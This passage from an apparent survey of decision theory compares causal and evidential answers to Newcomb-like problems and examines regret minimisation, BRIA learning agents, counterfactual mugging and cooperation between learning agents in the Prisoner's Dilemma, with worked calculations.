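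Suppose the agent first chooses between two rooms. Room 1 gives it $35, and in Room 2 it faces the Frustrater. An agent that knows it follows causal decision theory expects to open an empty box in Room 2, so it takes the $35, although it could have had $40 for certain by entering Room 2 and taking the envelope. This violates what Spencer calls the Guaranteed Principle, which says that if an agent knows that some option in one decision yields a certain amount, and that every option in another decision yields less, then it should prefer to face the first decision. Spencer faults the agent for being disposed to choose so badly in Room 2 that it is better off avoiding the room, but doesn't blame it for choosing Room 1, given what it knows about itself.

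Spencer relies on this principle because sure losses over several decisions don't always show irrationality. In another of Spencer's cases, a causal agent makes two choices that together lose $15 for certain, when a different pair would have gained $25. Spencer thinks each choice is rational when the agent makes it. On this view, the $0.20 that the causal buyer pays on Monday does not by itself refute causal decision theory.

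### Replies from defenders of causal decision theory

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that the causal buyer should keep updating their beliefs while deliberating. As they lean towards one box, the other looks more likely to be full, and if they lean towards buying nothing, both do. No choice is stable, so Schwarz recommends staying undecided and letting the indecision resolve itself somehow. If the seller can't foresee how it will be resolved, a buyer who is equally likely to take either box gains $0.50 on average, which is better than the evidential buyer's $0.

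If the seller can foresee it, this advice no longer works. Schwarz sees no appeal in buying a box even then, but allows that rationality might not settle what to do. If so, someone who knows they will foolishly buy a box on Tuesday should pay the $0.20 on Monday. This leaves causal decision theory without clear advice against a good predictor, which is the case the example was designed for.

Tossing a coin doesn't reliably protect the buyer either. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that standard causal decision theory never strictly prefers a coin toss, because it always rates at least one of the boxes as highly. A buyer who breaks ties alphabetically therefore also follows the theory, and the seller can predict which box that buyer will choose. The seller can also empty the boxes if the buyer tosses a coin. Tossing then causes a loss, so a causal buyer won't do it and faces the original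 offer again.

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, argues that the appeal of Spencer's envelope comes from aversion to risk. A risk-averse agent might value a gamble by starting from its worst outcome and multiplying each possible improvement by the square of its probability. Suppose the agent thinks the Frustrater predicted the envelope with probability 0.5 and each box with probability 0.25. A given box then contains at least $50 with probability 0.75 and $100 with probability 0.25, so its value is

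0.75² × 50 + 0.25² × 50 = 31.25.

This is less than the $40 in the envelope. A causal agent that expects to take the envelope also has no reason to avoid Room 2. Solomon claims only that Spencer's examples add no new difficulty to the old dispute about this kind of risk aversion, not that it is rational.

The reply depends on the agent's beliefs. If a causal agent is sure that the Frustrater predicted the envelope, it is also sure that each box contains $50, so it takes a box however risk-averse it is. A more accurate seller could also exploit the same attitude to risk in the original offer. A box that contains $5 with probability 1/2 is worth $1.25 to a risk-averse causal buyer who squares probabilities, so the buyer still pays $1. If the seller is right 90% of the time, the box the buyer takes contains only $0.50 on average.

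Two further changes to causal decision theory help in part. A buyer who sticks on Tuesday to the plan that looked best on Monday won't pay the $0.20, but still loses money on average when there is only one decision. A buyer who considers several probability distributions, and judges each option by the worst of them, refuses both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention this second change as a possible repair, but it resembles infra-Bayesian reasoning and may bring the same excessive caution.

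### Regret and advice from experts

Learning theorists usually judge an agent by its regret, the reward that the best fixed alternative would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. An agent is Hannan consistent if its regret per round falls to 0 or below in the limit. An agent can meet this standard even with low rewards, if no fixed alternative would have done much better.

The closest model to BRIA theory in this field is the adversarial bandit with expert advice. In each round, N experts each recommend one of K options. The learner chooses an option while an adversary assigns a payoff to every option, and the learner sees only the payoff of the option it chose. The adversary may respond to the learner's past choices but doesn't know its current one. The learner's regret is measured against the best single expert, so experts play the role that hypotheses play for a BRIA, except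 that they don't promise a payoff.

The standard algorithm is Exp4, whose name stands for exploration, exploitation, exponentiation and experts, according to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019). It gives each expert a weight and works with losses, which here are 1 minus the reward. A round has four steps:

1. Each expert recommends an option.
2. The algorithm picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and takes the recommended option.
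3. It divides the loss it suffers by the probability it had of taking that option, and uses the result as its estimate of the option's loss. It sets its estimates for all other options to 0.
4. It multiplies each expert's weight by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the estimated loss of the option that the expert recommended.

Dividing by the probability makes the estimates right on average, just as it corrects experts' scores in a decision market.

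With K options and N experts, the regret of Exp4 after T rounds is at most of order √(TK ln N). Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) proved in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* that the best possible rate is √(TK log(N/K)), if T is large enough and there are at least as many experts as options. With 2 options, 1,000 experts and 1,000,000 rounds, the best possible regret is about 3,500, or 0.0035 a round, up to a constant factor.

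The BRIA criterion gives no such rate. But Exp4 has to update every expert in every round, and its guarantee weakens as the number of experts grows. Most work on the problem assumes finitely many experts, as *Nonstochastic Bandits with Infinitely Many Experts* (2021) notes before extending the problem to infinitely many. The BRIA auction already covers infinitely many hypotheses.

### Regret when the environment predicts the agent

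A deterministic agent cannot be Hannan consistent in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. If it takes a₀, it gets 1/2 and a₁ would have paid 1. If it takes a₁, it gets 0 and a₀ would have paid 1/2. Its regret against an expert that always recommends the option it doesn't take is therefore 1/2 in every round. If the only experts are "always a₀" and "always a₁", the lowest average regret it can achieve is 1/4, by alternating between the two options.

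This changes if the agent can randomise. Suppose it takes a₀ with probability q, and the predictor runs the same program with separate random numbers. Then a₁ pays 1 with probability q, whatever the agent draws, so the agent's expected reward is

q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × q = 1.5q − q².

Always taking a₀ would have earned 1/2, and always taking a₁ would have earned q against the same predictions. (The calculation is an illustration, not a published result.)

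| Probability q of taking a₀ | Expected reward | Reward of always a₀ | Reward of always a₁ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 0.3125 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0.5625 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Regret is zero at q = 1/2, but reward is highest at q = 3/4. Exp4 would move towards 1/2, because at any higher q it would learn that a₁ gives more reward than a₀ and take a₁ more often. This would lower both q and the reward from a₁. At q = 1/2 the agent earns 0.5, the same as it would get by taking a₀ every time.

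The problem is that no agent could earn the amounts in the "always a₁" column, because an agent that always took a₁ would face different predictions and get 0. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, make the same objection about adversaries that react to past choices. They point out that a learner can achieve low regret either by earning more or by making the alternatives look worse. If some action makes the adversary give every option the maximum loss in the next round, a learner that repeats this action has almost no regret.

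In their second example, the adversary is a kind of predictor. It copies the calculations of Exp3, which is Exp4 without experts, and sets each option's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 will take it. With two options, Exp3 moves towards choosing each half the time and loses about 1/2 per round. A player who always took the same option would lose almost nothing per round, because the copied calculations would give that option less and less probability.

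Arora and colleagues propose measuring policy regret instead, which compares the agent's reward with what it would have earned by following an alternative throughout, taking into account how the adversary would have responded. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) still treats policy regret as the natural benchmark when opponents are strategic. If the comparison lets the prediction change too, an agent that always takes a₀ in the Simplified Adversarial Offer has no policy regret, since always taking a₁ would earn 0.

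But no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary. An adversary can give the maximum loss forever if the learner's first action was the wrong one, much as the lever ruins all later rounds for a BRIA. Arora and colleagues prove that a learner can achieve low policy regret against adversaries that remember only a fixed number of rounds. The learner repeats each action for a block of rounds longer than that memory and treats the block as a single round. With a finite set of options, policy regret over T rounds then grows no faster than about T^(2/3).

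### Should a rational agent need a private coin?

Oesterheld and colleagues concede that, in practice, artificial agents can nearly always randomise. To predict an agent that wanted to be unpredictable, an adversary would need its source code, the exact state of the machine and every outside input, including video streams and the output of any hardware random number generator. An agent with a source of randomness that the adversary can't predict can achieve low regret in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, and Exp4 does so at a known rate.

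They reply that a theory of rationality should assume as little as possible about the problems an agent faces. An agent may not have a private coin in some situations, and they find it odd for a theory of learning to depend on such situations being rare. This seems right for a general standard of rationality, because an agent without a coin still has to choose but cannot reach the target of regret minimisation. The objection matters much less for an engineer whose system has a good random number generator.

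Their other argument applies even when the coin is available. The regret criterion may require the agent to use randomness badly. In a version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent's payoff depends on a prediction of its choice, minimising regret means minimising reward. The table shows a milder case, in which an agent that moves from q = 3/4 to q = 1/2 eliminates its regret but loses a ninth of its reward.

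BRIA theory avoids that demand by not assigning rewards to untaken options, but it gives up the known learning rates and doesn't lead the agent to an average reward of 0.5625. Suppose an agent takes a₀ with probability 3/4 in every round. Whenever it takes a₁, it gets 1 with probability 3/4, so the hypothesis "take a₁, promise 0.7" does better than it promises. To cover this hypothesis, the agent would eventually have to estimate at least 0.7 in every round, but it earns only 0.5625 on average, so it would overestimate its rewards. An agent that uses the same probability in every round can satisfy the BRIA criterion only at q = 1/2, where it earns 0.5 on average.

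## Newcomb's problem: being rewarded for what one is predicted to do

In Newcomb's problem, unlike in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a prediction can earn the agent a large reward. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Beforehand, a predictor studied the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent knows all this and thinks the predictor is probably right, but doesn't know the prediction. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of the problem in 1969. Neal (2026) observes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that 57 years of debate have not led to a consensus.

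### The evidential and causal answers

Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, whatever the choice, taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. One box is worth more on average whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%. The best argument for taking one box, known as the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection to causal decision theory, is that people who do so usually leave as millionaires, unlike people who take both. *Newcomb University* cites Ahmed's claim that one-boxing will surely enrich us.

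Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the predictor has already either filled the opaque box or left it empty. If the opaque box contains $1,000,000 with probability q, taking it alone has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes adds $1,000, whatever q is. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whether it was full or empty.

The two theories use different expectations, which Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes as follows:

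- Evidential: choose the act a with the highest E(U | A = a).
- Causal: choose the act a with the highest E(U(a)).

A is the agent's act and U is the agent's utility. The first expectation averages utility over cases in which agents actually do a. U(a) is the utility that would result if an outside intervention made the agent do a and everything the act doesn't cause stayed the same.

The difference matters in ordinary statistics too. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers then get cancer more often, but quitting would not lower anyone's risk. A causal theorist thinks that leaving $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem is the same mistake as quitting smoking to avoid cancer in this example.

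Neal strengthens the causal case by asking how a predictor could work in practice. It might use statistical patterns in facts such as a participant's age and course grades, and it would need only modest accuracy. At 51%, one box is worth $510,000 by the evidential calculation and both are worth $491,000. But it is hard to believe that someone should give up $1,000 because their grades slightly favour one prediction. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 31% of philosophers surveyed in 2020 favoured one box and 39% favoured both. Among specialists in decision theory, 73% favoured both.

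### How a BRIA learns to take one box

To fit the problem to the range of a BRIA's rewards, let the opaque box hold 0.9 or nothing and the transparent box hold 0.1. The agent faces the problem in every round, and the predictor always foresees its choice. Taking only the opaque box therefore yields 0.9, and taking both yields 0.1.

The hypothesis "take both, promise 1" promises the reward a causal theorist hopes to get by taking both boxes. But each time the agent tests it, the predictor foresees the test and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent receives 0.1 instead of 1, so the hypothesis's record falls by 0.9. The hypothesis "take one, promise 0.9" always yields the reward it promises, so by Theorem 3 a BRIA's average reward must be at least 0.9 in the limit.

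Suppose these are the only two hypotheses in the auction, with the honest one listed first. Under the example allowance schedule, the overpromising hypothesis has about 0.1 left after each test and needs more than 0.9 to win again. Accumulating the difference takes so long that each test comes roughly 25 times as late as the one before.

Theorem 3 requires that the agent receive at least 0.9 in every round in which it takes one box, even when it does so only as a test. A predictor that foresees the agent's habits but not its tests doesn't satisfy this, because an agent that usually takes both boxes would find the opaque box empty whenever it tried taking one. The theorem needs no assumption about rounds in which the agent takes both boxes. But the conclusion that the agent almost always takes one box requires the predictor to foresee those rounds too, because otherwise the agent might earn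 its 0.9 by taking both boxes when the predictor expects it to take one.

A predictor that relies only on the agent's past choices can reverse the result. Suppose it fills the opaque box whenever the agent took one box in most of the last 100 rounds. A hypothesis can then work out from those choices whether the box is full, recommend taking both boxes, and promise exactly what they contain. A BRIA must earn at least as much on average as the hypothesis promises, and it earns 0.1 less each time it takes one box. The share of rounds in which it takes one box therefore goes to zero, the opaque box is nearly always empty, and its average reward falls to 0.1. Taking one box would increase the reward available in later rounds, but a BRIA ignores this effect when it chooses.

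The predictor doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. If it errs at random in 10% of rounds, independently of everything the agent does, taking one box yields 0.81 on average and taking both yields 0.19. By Theorem 8, which covers random payoffs, the agent's average reward must then be at least 0.81.

Oesterheld and colleagues say that in such cases BRIAs generally make the choice that evidential decision theory recommends. However, a BRIA doesn't need the probability that the box is full given each choice, as an evidential theorist does. Oesterheld and colleagues know of no formal account of how to assign such probabilities in Newcomb-like problems.

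### When low regret means low reward

Oesterheld and colleagues use a graded version of the problem to criticise regret minimisation. The agent takes option a₁, which corresponds to one box, with probability p. The environment knows p but not the outcome of the agent's random draw. It sets the value of a₁ at 1/4 + p/2, and makes a₂ worth p/4 more. The expected reward is therefore

1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p) × p/4.

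If the values were held fixed, an agent that always took a₂ would earn 1/4 + 3p/4. The regret is the difference between the two, p²/4.

| Probability p of a₁ | Value of a₁ | Value of a₂ | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Reward and regret both rise with p. An agent that minimises its regret therefore always takes a₂ and gets 1/4, the lowest reward possible, when it could have had 3/4.

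In another version, a₂ is always worth the same as a₁. Every agent then has zero regret, although always taking a₁ still yields 3/4 and never taking it yields 1/4. This version is harder for a defender of regret to dismiss, because the agent with the higher reward never passed up a better option.

A BRIA that doesn't randomise has p = 1 in every round in which it takes a₁, including tests. Taking a₁ therefore always yields 3/4, and by Theorem 3 the BRIA must average at least 3/4. If it instead randomised and tested a₁ with only a small probability, the environment would respond to that probability, so a test would yield little more than 1/4 and the theorem would guarantee only 1/4.

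### The causal theorist's reply

A causal theorist can accept all these calculations and still deny that taking one box is rational. On this view, people who take one box are richer because the predictor gave them better options. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that which theory does better depends on how one measures success. If the contents of the boxes are held fixed, taking both always earns $1,000 more.

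Schwarz allows that an engineer might compare dispositions over an agent's whole life, including the better opportunities that some dispositions bring. But even then the ranking depends on the environment, because someone might offer bad options to exactly the agents who follow the theory that recommends taking one box.

The same reply applies to a BRIA. When it took one box, that box was full, so in its records it credits the choice with money that depended on the prediction. In the same way, someone reading a survey can blame smoking for a cancer that a gene causes.

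However, no experiment in these rounds can show what the other choice would have yielded. Demski argues similarly in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that if payoffs depend on which action the agent takes, experiments alone can't distinguish competing hypotheses about those payoffs. The causal theorist instead infers what the other choice would have yielded from knowledge of how the boxes work. BRIA theory assigns no reward to untaken options, so it doesn't refute a causal theorist who knows the mechanism.

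The two sides may agree about near-perfect predictors. Neal argues that such a predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, and that a simulated participant couldn't tell that they were simulated. Suppose a participant thinks they are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, and cares only about the real person's money. Taking one box causes the predictor to add $1,000,000 if they are the simulation, and costs $1,000 if they are real. On average, it causes a gain of $499,500, so even causal decision theory recommends it. This argument assumes that an accurate simulation of a person would be conscious, which is controversial.

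### Reinforcement learners in Newcomb-like environments

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied how standard learning algorithms behave when rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. They considered value-based learners, which estimate each action's reward from experience, mostly take the action with the highest estimate, and explore the others less and less often.

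In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that takes one box with probability p gets an average of 10p when it takes one box and 10p + 5 when it takes both. A learner that takes one box 95% of the time therefore averages 9.5 from one box and 14.5 from both. It starts to take both more often, which lowers the rewards of both actions. Always taking both boxes yields 5, and always taking one yields 10.

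Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner explores forever, has accurate estimates in the limit and settles on a policy, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every action it prescribes is the best available, given that the environment has predicted that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. If the learner stops exploring, it can also get stuck on taking one box, because it no longer finds out what taking both would yield.

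In some environments these learners can't settle. One example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move as often as the learner does, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −10. In simulations, the learners kept switching between moves in cycles that grew longer.

These learners end up taking both boxes, while a BRIA ends up taking one, because the predictors differ. Bell and colleagues' predictor knows the learner's probabilities but not its random draws, so it doesn't foresee an exploratory choice. They note that if it predicted each action with fixed accuracy, this would be an ordinary learning problem. They consider their version more realistic for AI, since software can randomise and others may know its source code. Their example is a self-driving car that drives cautiously, which works well in a small trial. Once other drivers know that all such cars are cautious,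 they cut in front of them, and driving cautiously becomes slower and less safe than it was in the trial.

One remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian agent that does this, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. It took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is optimal for those amounts. But the agent knew all the rewards and the accuracy in advance, so the experiment shows that it can calculate the right policy but doesn't show that it can learn it.

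*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies Bayesian agents that predict their own actions together with everything else. Each choice therefore counts as evidence about other parts of the world that resemble the agent, so these agents reason evidentially without being programmed to. Their convergence results, unlike those of BRIA theory, require a grain of truth, which here means that the agent's hypotheses must include a correct one about the whole universe, including the agent itself.

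### A predictor no stronger than the agent

Scott Garrabrant's version of the problem removes the predictor's advantage. The agent takes $5 or $10, and a logical inductor gives a probability P that it will take $5. The agent uses the same inductor to make its choice. Its utility is

(A + 100P)/1000,

where A is the amount it takes.

| | Inductor expects $5 (P = 1) | Inductor expects $10 (P = 0) |
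|---|---|---|
| Agent takes $5 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| Agent takes $10 | 0.110 | 0.010 |

An agent that always took $5, and was known to do so, would get 0.105 per round. But an agent with forced exploration learns to take $10. Because it can look up P before choosing, and the inductor can't predict in which rounds it will explore, the agent finds that $10 yields 0.005 more than $5 at any given P. It takes $10 more and more often, P falls, and its utility ends up near 0.010, or about 0.011 if it explores in 1% of rounds.

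This differs from the standard problem because the agent knows the prediction, as if both boxes were transparent. Its choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction, so even evidential reasoning favours $10. *Embedded Agency* describes a general pattern behind such cases, in which exploration misleads an agent when something else in the environment behaves like it, such as a similar agent or a good model of it.

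Whether a BRIA would do better depends on what its hypotheses can compute and what the predictor can foresee. If P is efficiently computable, or the description of the options reveals it, a hypothesis can recommend $10 and promise exactly (10 + 100P)/1000. By Theorem 3, the BRIA must average at least as much as this hypothesis promises. It gets 0.005 less than the promised amount whenever it takes $5, so it must take $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A competent predictor will foresee this, so the BRIA will also end up with an average reward of 0.010.

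If the predictor instead correctly predicts every round in which the BRIA takes $5, including tests, then taking $5 always yields 0.105, so by Theorem 3 the BRIA must average at least 0.105. This predictor is stronger than the one in Garrabrant's example, because the BRIA's hypotheses must be unable to compute the predictor's forecasts. If they could, the previous argument would also apply, and the two requirements would conflict.

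No theorem in the paper settles the cases in between, where the hypotheses can't compute the forecast but the forecaster doesn't reliably foresee tests. An agent that usually takes $5 might then get 0.110 by taking $10 when the forecaster doesn't expect it, so a hypothesis promising slightly less would prove reliable. The BRIA could not match that promise by taking $5. But if the forecaster foresees only some tests, the outcome may depend on which rounds the agent chooses for them.

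### Being rewarded for what one would have done

A stronger predictor solves that problem but allows another, a form of what decision theorists call counterfactual mugging. In Garrabrant's version, the agent sees a random bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal chances, before it takes $5 or $10. The predictor is much more powerful than the agent but doesn't know the bit. Let Q be the probability it gives to the agent's taking $5 if b is 0. The agent's utility is

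(A + 100bQ)/1000.

When b is 1, the agent therefore gains up to 0.1 for what it would have done if b had been 0. If the predictor knows the agent's policy, the four possible policies have these results:

| Policy | Utility when b = 0 | Utility when b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always $5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| $5 if b = 0, $10 if b = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
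| $10 if b = 0, $5 if b = 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

An agent would choose the third policy before seeing the bit, but has no reason to follow it afterwards. If b is 0, the agent cannot get the bonus, and $10 is worth more than $5. If b is 1, its action cannot change what it would have done if b had been 0. An agent that learns the best action for each value of the bit therefore takes $10 every time and averages 0.010, less than a fifth of what it could have averaged.

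People with secrets often face such situations. Someone who refuses to answer certain questions only when they have something to hide gives themselves away by refusing. To protect any future secrets, they must also refuse when they have nothing to hide, even though refusing is awkward. A poker player who never bluffs has a similar problem, since opponents will fold whenever that player bets heavily.

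A BRIA can't settle on the best policy either. Suppose it followed that policy in nearly all rounds, and the predictor knew it. When b is 0, the hypothesis "take $10, promise 0.010" is always accurate, so the BRIA must come to estimate at least 0.010 in those rounds, although it gets only 0.005. It can't compensate with low estimates when b is 1, because a hypothesis that recommends $10 and promises just under 0.110 is reliable in those rounds. Its estimates would average about 0.060 and its rewards 0.0575, so it would keep overestimating, which a BRIA can't do.

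The usual remedy is updateless decision theory, in which the agent follows the policy that looked best before it saw anything. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) also argues that an agent should evaluate a choice by supposing that every instance of its decision procedure, including the predictor's copy, makes that choice. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), an agent that wants to act as it would ideally have committed itself to act must choose a decision rule instead of a single decision, and must stop conditioning on what it has observed.

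This remedy has a drawback in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. A policy of taking one box still earns the million, but someone who follows it leaves behind $1,000 that they can see and could safely take. A review of *Newcomb's Problem* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that Greene's "success-first" approach has this consequence when used to judge dispositions by their results. Schwarz calls such advice insane, but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

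A BRIA could learn the best policy if each round offered the four policies as options before revealing the bit, and the agent could not change its choice afterward. The third policy would then be worth 0.0575 on average, and by Theorem 8 the BRIA would have to earn at least that.

The remedy is harder to apply when the unknown fact is mathematical and the agent learns it by thinking. A Bayesian agent can work out which policy looked best under its prior, but a logical inductor has no comparable prior, because its early prices may be badly wrong about anything it hadn't had time to learn. Nobody has found a satisfactory way to combine updatelessness with logical uncertainty, and Demski says none of the proposals in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* deals with counterfactual mugging.

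## The Prisoner's Dilemma between two learning agents

When two learning agents play a game against each other, each is part of the other's environment, and each may gain by predicting the other. Oesterheld and colleagues apply their theory to this situation, with the Prisoner's Dilemma as the main example. In every round, both agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose the rewards are as follows:

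| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.7 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 1 | 0.3 |

Each player receives 0.7 if the other player cooperates, plus 0.3 if the player itself defects. Defecting therefore earns 0.3 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, but mutual cooperation gives each player more than mutual defection. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Regret minimisers end up at mutual defection, as do players who use fictitious play, in which each player makes the best response to the frequencies of the other's past moves.

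### What two BRIAs can learn to do

Theorem 5 of Oesterheld and colleagues is a folk theorem, the usual name in game theory for a result that a wide range of outcomes is possible. A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee itself with a single fixed action. In this game that is 0.3, which a player guarantees by defecting. If a probability distribution over pairs of actions gives both players more than their maximin payoffs on average, then, whatever hypotheses the agents have to cover, there are two BRIAs whose long-run frequencies of play come as close to that distribution as one likes.

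Conversely, two BRIAs can't do worse than their maximin payoffs in the limit if their hypothesis sets contain all deterministic rules that run in constant time. This follows from Theorem 3, since defecting guarantees each agent at least 0.3.

The other half needs a construction. To get close to full cooperation, let both agents estimate 0.4 in every round, and let a random draw that they share decide what they do:

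| Share of rounds | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Reward of agent 1 | Reward of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1% | Tests cooperation | Defects | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | Tests defection | Defects | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1% | Defects | Tests cooperation | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | Defects | Tests defection | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each agent averages 0.688, well above its estimate of 0.4, so neither overestimates.

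For coverage, consider any hypothesis that promises more than 0.4 infinitely often. The draw is independent of the hypotheses, so the agent almost surely tests this one infinitely often in rounds where the hypothesis makes such a promise. The other agent defects in all of those rounds, so each such test earns at most 0.3 and lowers the hypothesis's record by more than 0.1. The record goes to minus infinity, and the agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis forever. For instance, the agent tests "defect, promise 1" about 100 times in the first 10,000 rounds, and that hypothesis's record falls to about −70.

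The same steps work for other games. The estimate must lie above the player's maximin payoff but below what the agreed pattern of play contributes to the player's average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma here, that contribution is 0.96 × 0.7 = 0.672.

The hypotheses must not be able to predict the draw. Otherwise, one of them could recommend defecting and promise 1 only in the rounds when both agents will cooperate. The agent would reject that hypothesis in every such round without ever testing it there, and coverage would fail. Oesterheld and colleagues use true randomness for simplicity and note that a non-random sequence would also work if the hypotheses could not distinguish it from a random one.

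The agents also reject the hypothesis "cooperate, promise 0.7", even though they both cooperate and get 0.7 in 96% of rounds. Those rounds don't count as tests. In the rounds that do count, the other agent defects, and the hypothesis gets 0. Requiring an agent to list its tests in advance was supposed to stop it from choosing only losing rounds as tests, but here the draw tells both agents when to defect, so they know in advance which rounds those are.

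### Why this is not a repeated-game result

Game theorists have long known that cooperation is possible when the same players meet again and again. In the usual argument, each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever (a "grim trigger"). A player who defects gets 1 instead of 0.7 once, and 0.3 instead of 0.7 in every later round. If each round counts for a fraction δ of the one before, cooperation is worth it when

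0.7/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + 0.3δ/(1 − δ),

which means δ must be at least 3/7, or about 0.43. A player who cares only about the present round has δ = 0 and always defects.

BRIAs pursue reward only in the present round, so later punishment can't deter them. In the construction above, an agent's defection has no effect on what the other does afterwards. Instead, whenever one agent tests defection, the other defects in the same round, as if it had foreseen the test. This makes the situation closer to Newcomb's problem than to a long business relationship.

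For this reason, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest BRIAs as a model of superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's name for cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Hofstadter argued that equally rational players must reach the same conclusion, so each should choose as if choosing for both. The agents in the construction, by contrast, cooperate without relying on any similarity between them.

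Hofstadter's argument fits another case much better, though the paper doesn't work it out. Suppose the two agents are exact copies of one deterministic auction, with the same list of hypotheses and the same way of breaking ties. They make the same choice in the first round and get the same reward, so their accounts stay equal and they keep making the same choices. Cooperating then always yields 0.7 and defecting 0.3. By Theorem 3, each agent must average at least 0.7, so both cooperate in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

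This cooperation is fragile. If the agents are told which of them is player 1, a hypothesis can recommend defection to player 1 alone and promise a reward of 1. When player 1 tests the hypothesis, player 2 may still be cooperating, in which case player 1 receives the promised reward.

### Which outcome to expect

Theorem 5 shows that many outcomes are possible. Suppose player 1 defects against a cooperating player 2 in 55% of rounds, and both cooperate in the rest. Player 1 then averages 0.865 and player 2 averages 0.315. Both averages exceed 0.3, so some pair of BRIAs comes arbitrarily close to this outcome. Another pair cooperates in only 2% of rounds and defects in nearly all the others. The theorem gives no reason to expect cooperation rather than either of these outcomes.

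The construction also depends on someone designing the two agents together. If agent 2 cooperated at random in 96% of rounds, independently of agent 1's moves, defecting would earn agent 1 an average of 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.972. Theorem 8, on random payoffs, would require agent 1 to average at least that much, which it could do only by defecting in nearly every round. The same applies to agent 2, so two BRIAs can't both cooperate at some fixed rate with independent random choices. For them to cooperate, one agent's tests must be connected to the other's moves, whether through punishment or because the agents are copies that make matching choices.

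When Oesterheld and colleagues published the theory in 2023, nobody had proved what independently run auctions converge to. A small example, which is an illustration and not a published result, suggests that cooperation would be hard to maintain. In this example, each auction has three hypotheses: "cooperate, promise 0.7", "defect, promise 0.3" and "defect, promise 1". Both agents are cooperating, but their accounts are not synchronized.

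1. In agent 1's auction, "defect, promise 1" eventually saves slightly more than 0.7 and wins a round. Agent 2 is still cooperating, so the hypothesis pays about 0.7 and receives 1.
2. It can now bid its full promise. Agent 1 defects in every round, and the hypothesis gets back what it pays.
3. Agent 2's cooperative hypothesis loses 0.7 a round until it can no longer win. Agent 2 then defects as well.
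4. Agent 1's overpromising hypothesis now gets only 0.3 for each bid and soon runs low on money. Both agents are left defecting.

Cooperation would return only if the cooperative hypotheses won both auctions in the same round. A hypothesis that wins alone gets nothing, and its wealth then has to build up again from smaller and smaller allowances. With so few hypotheses, long stretches of mutual defection look likely. But a larger set might contain rules that recommend cooperating only in certain rounds, such as rounds 2, 4, 8 and 16, and both agents might then test cooperation together. The example doesn't show what happens in that case.

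The published theorems don't justify Nash equilibrium play, although Oesterheld and colleagues say in their conclusion that they have used the theory to justify it. Theorem 5 allows near-total cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

The gap is just as wide in matching pennies, where player 1 gets 1 if two coins show the same side and player 2 gets 1 if they differ. In equilibrium, each player chooses at random and wins half the time. But any fixed choice can lose, so both maximin payoffs are 0, and the theorem allows a pair of BRIAs in which player 1 wins about 90% of rounds. The paper's conclusion leaves open whether the frequencies of BRIAs' choices converge to Nash equilibria, or to correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal coordinates the players.

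### Programs that can read each other

BRIAs need no information about each other beyond the rewards they receive. Other work studies program games, in which each player submits a program that receives the source code of the other programs and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player could gain by submitting a different one.

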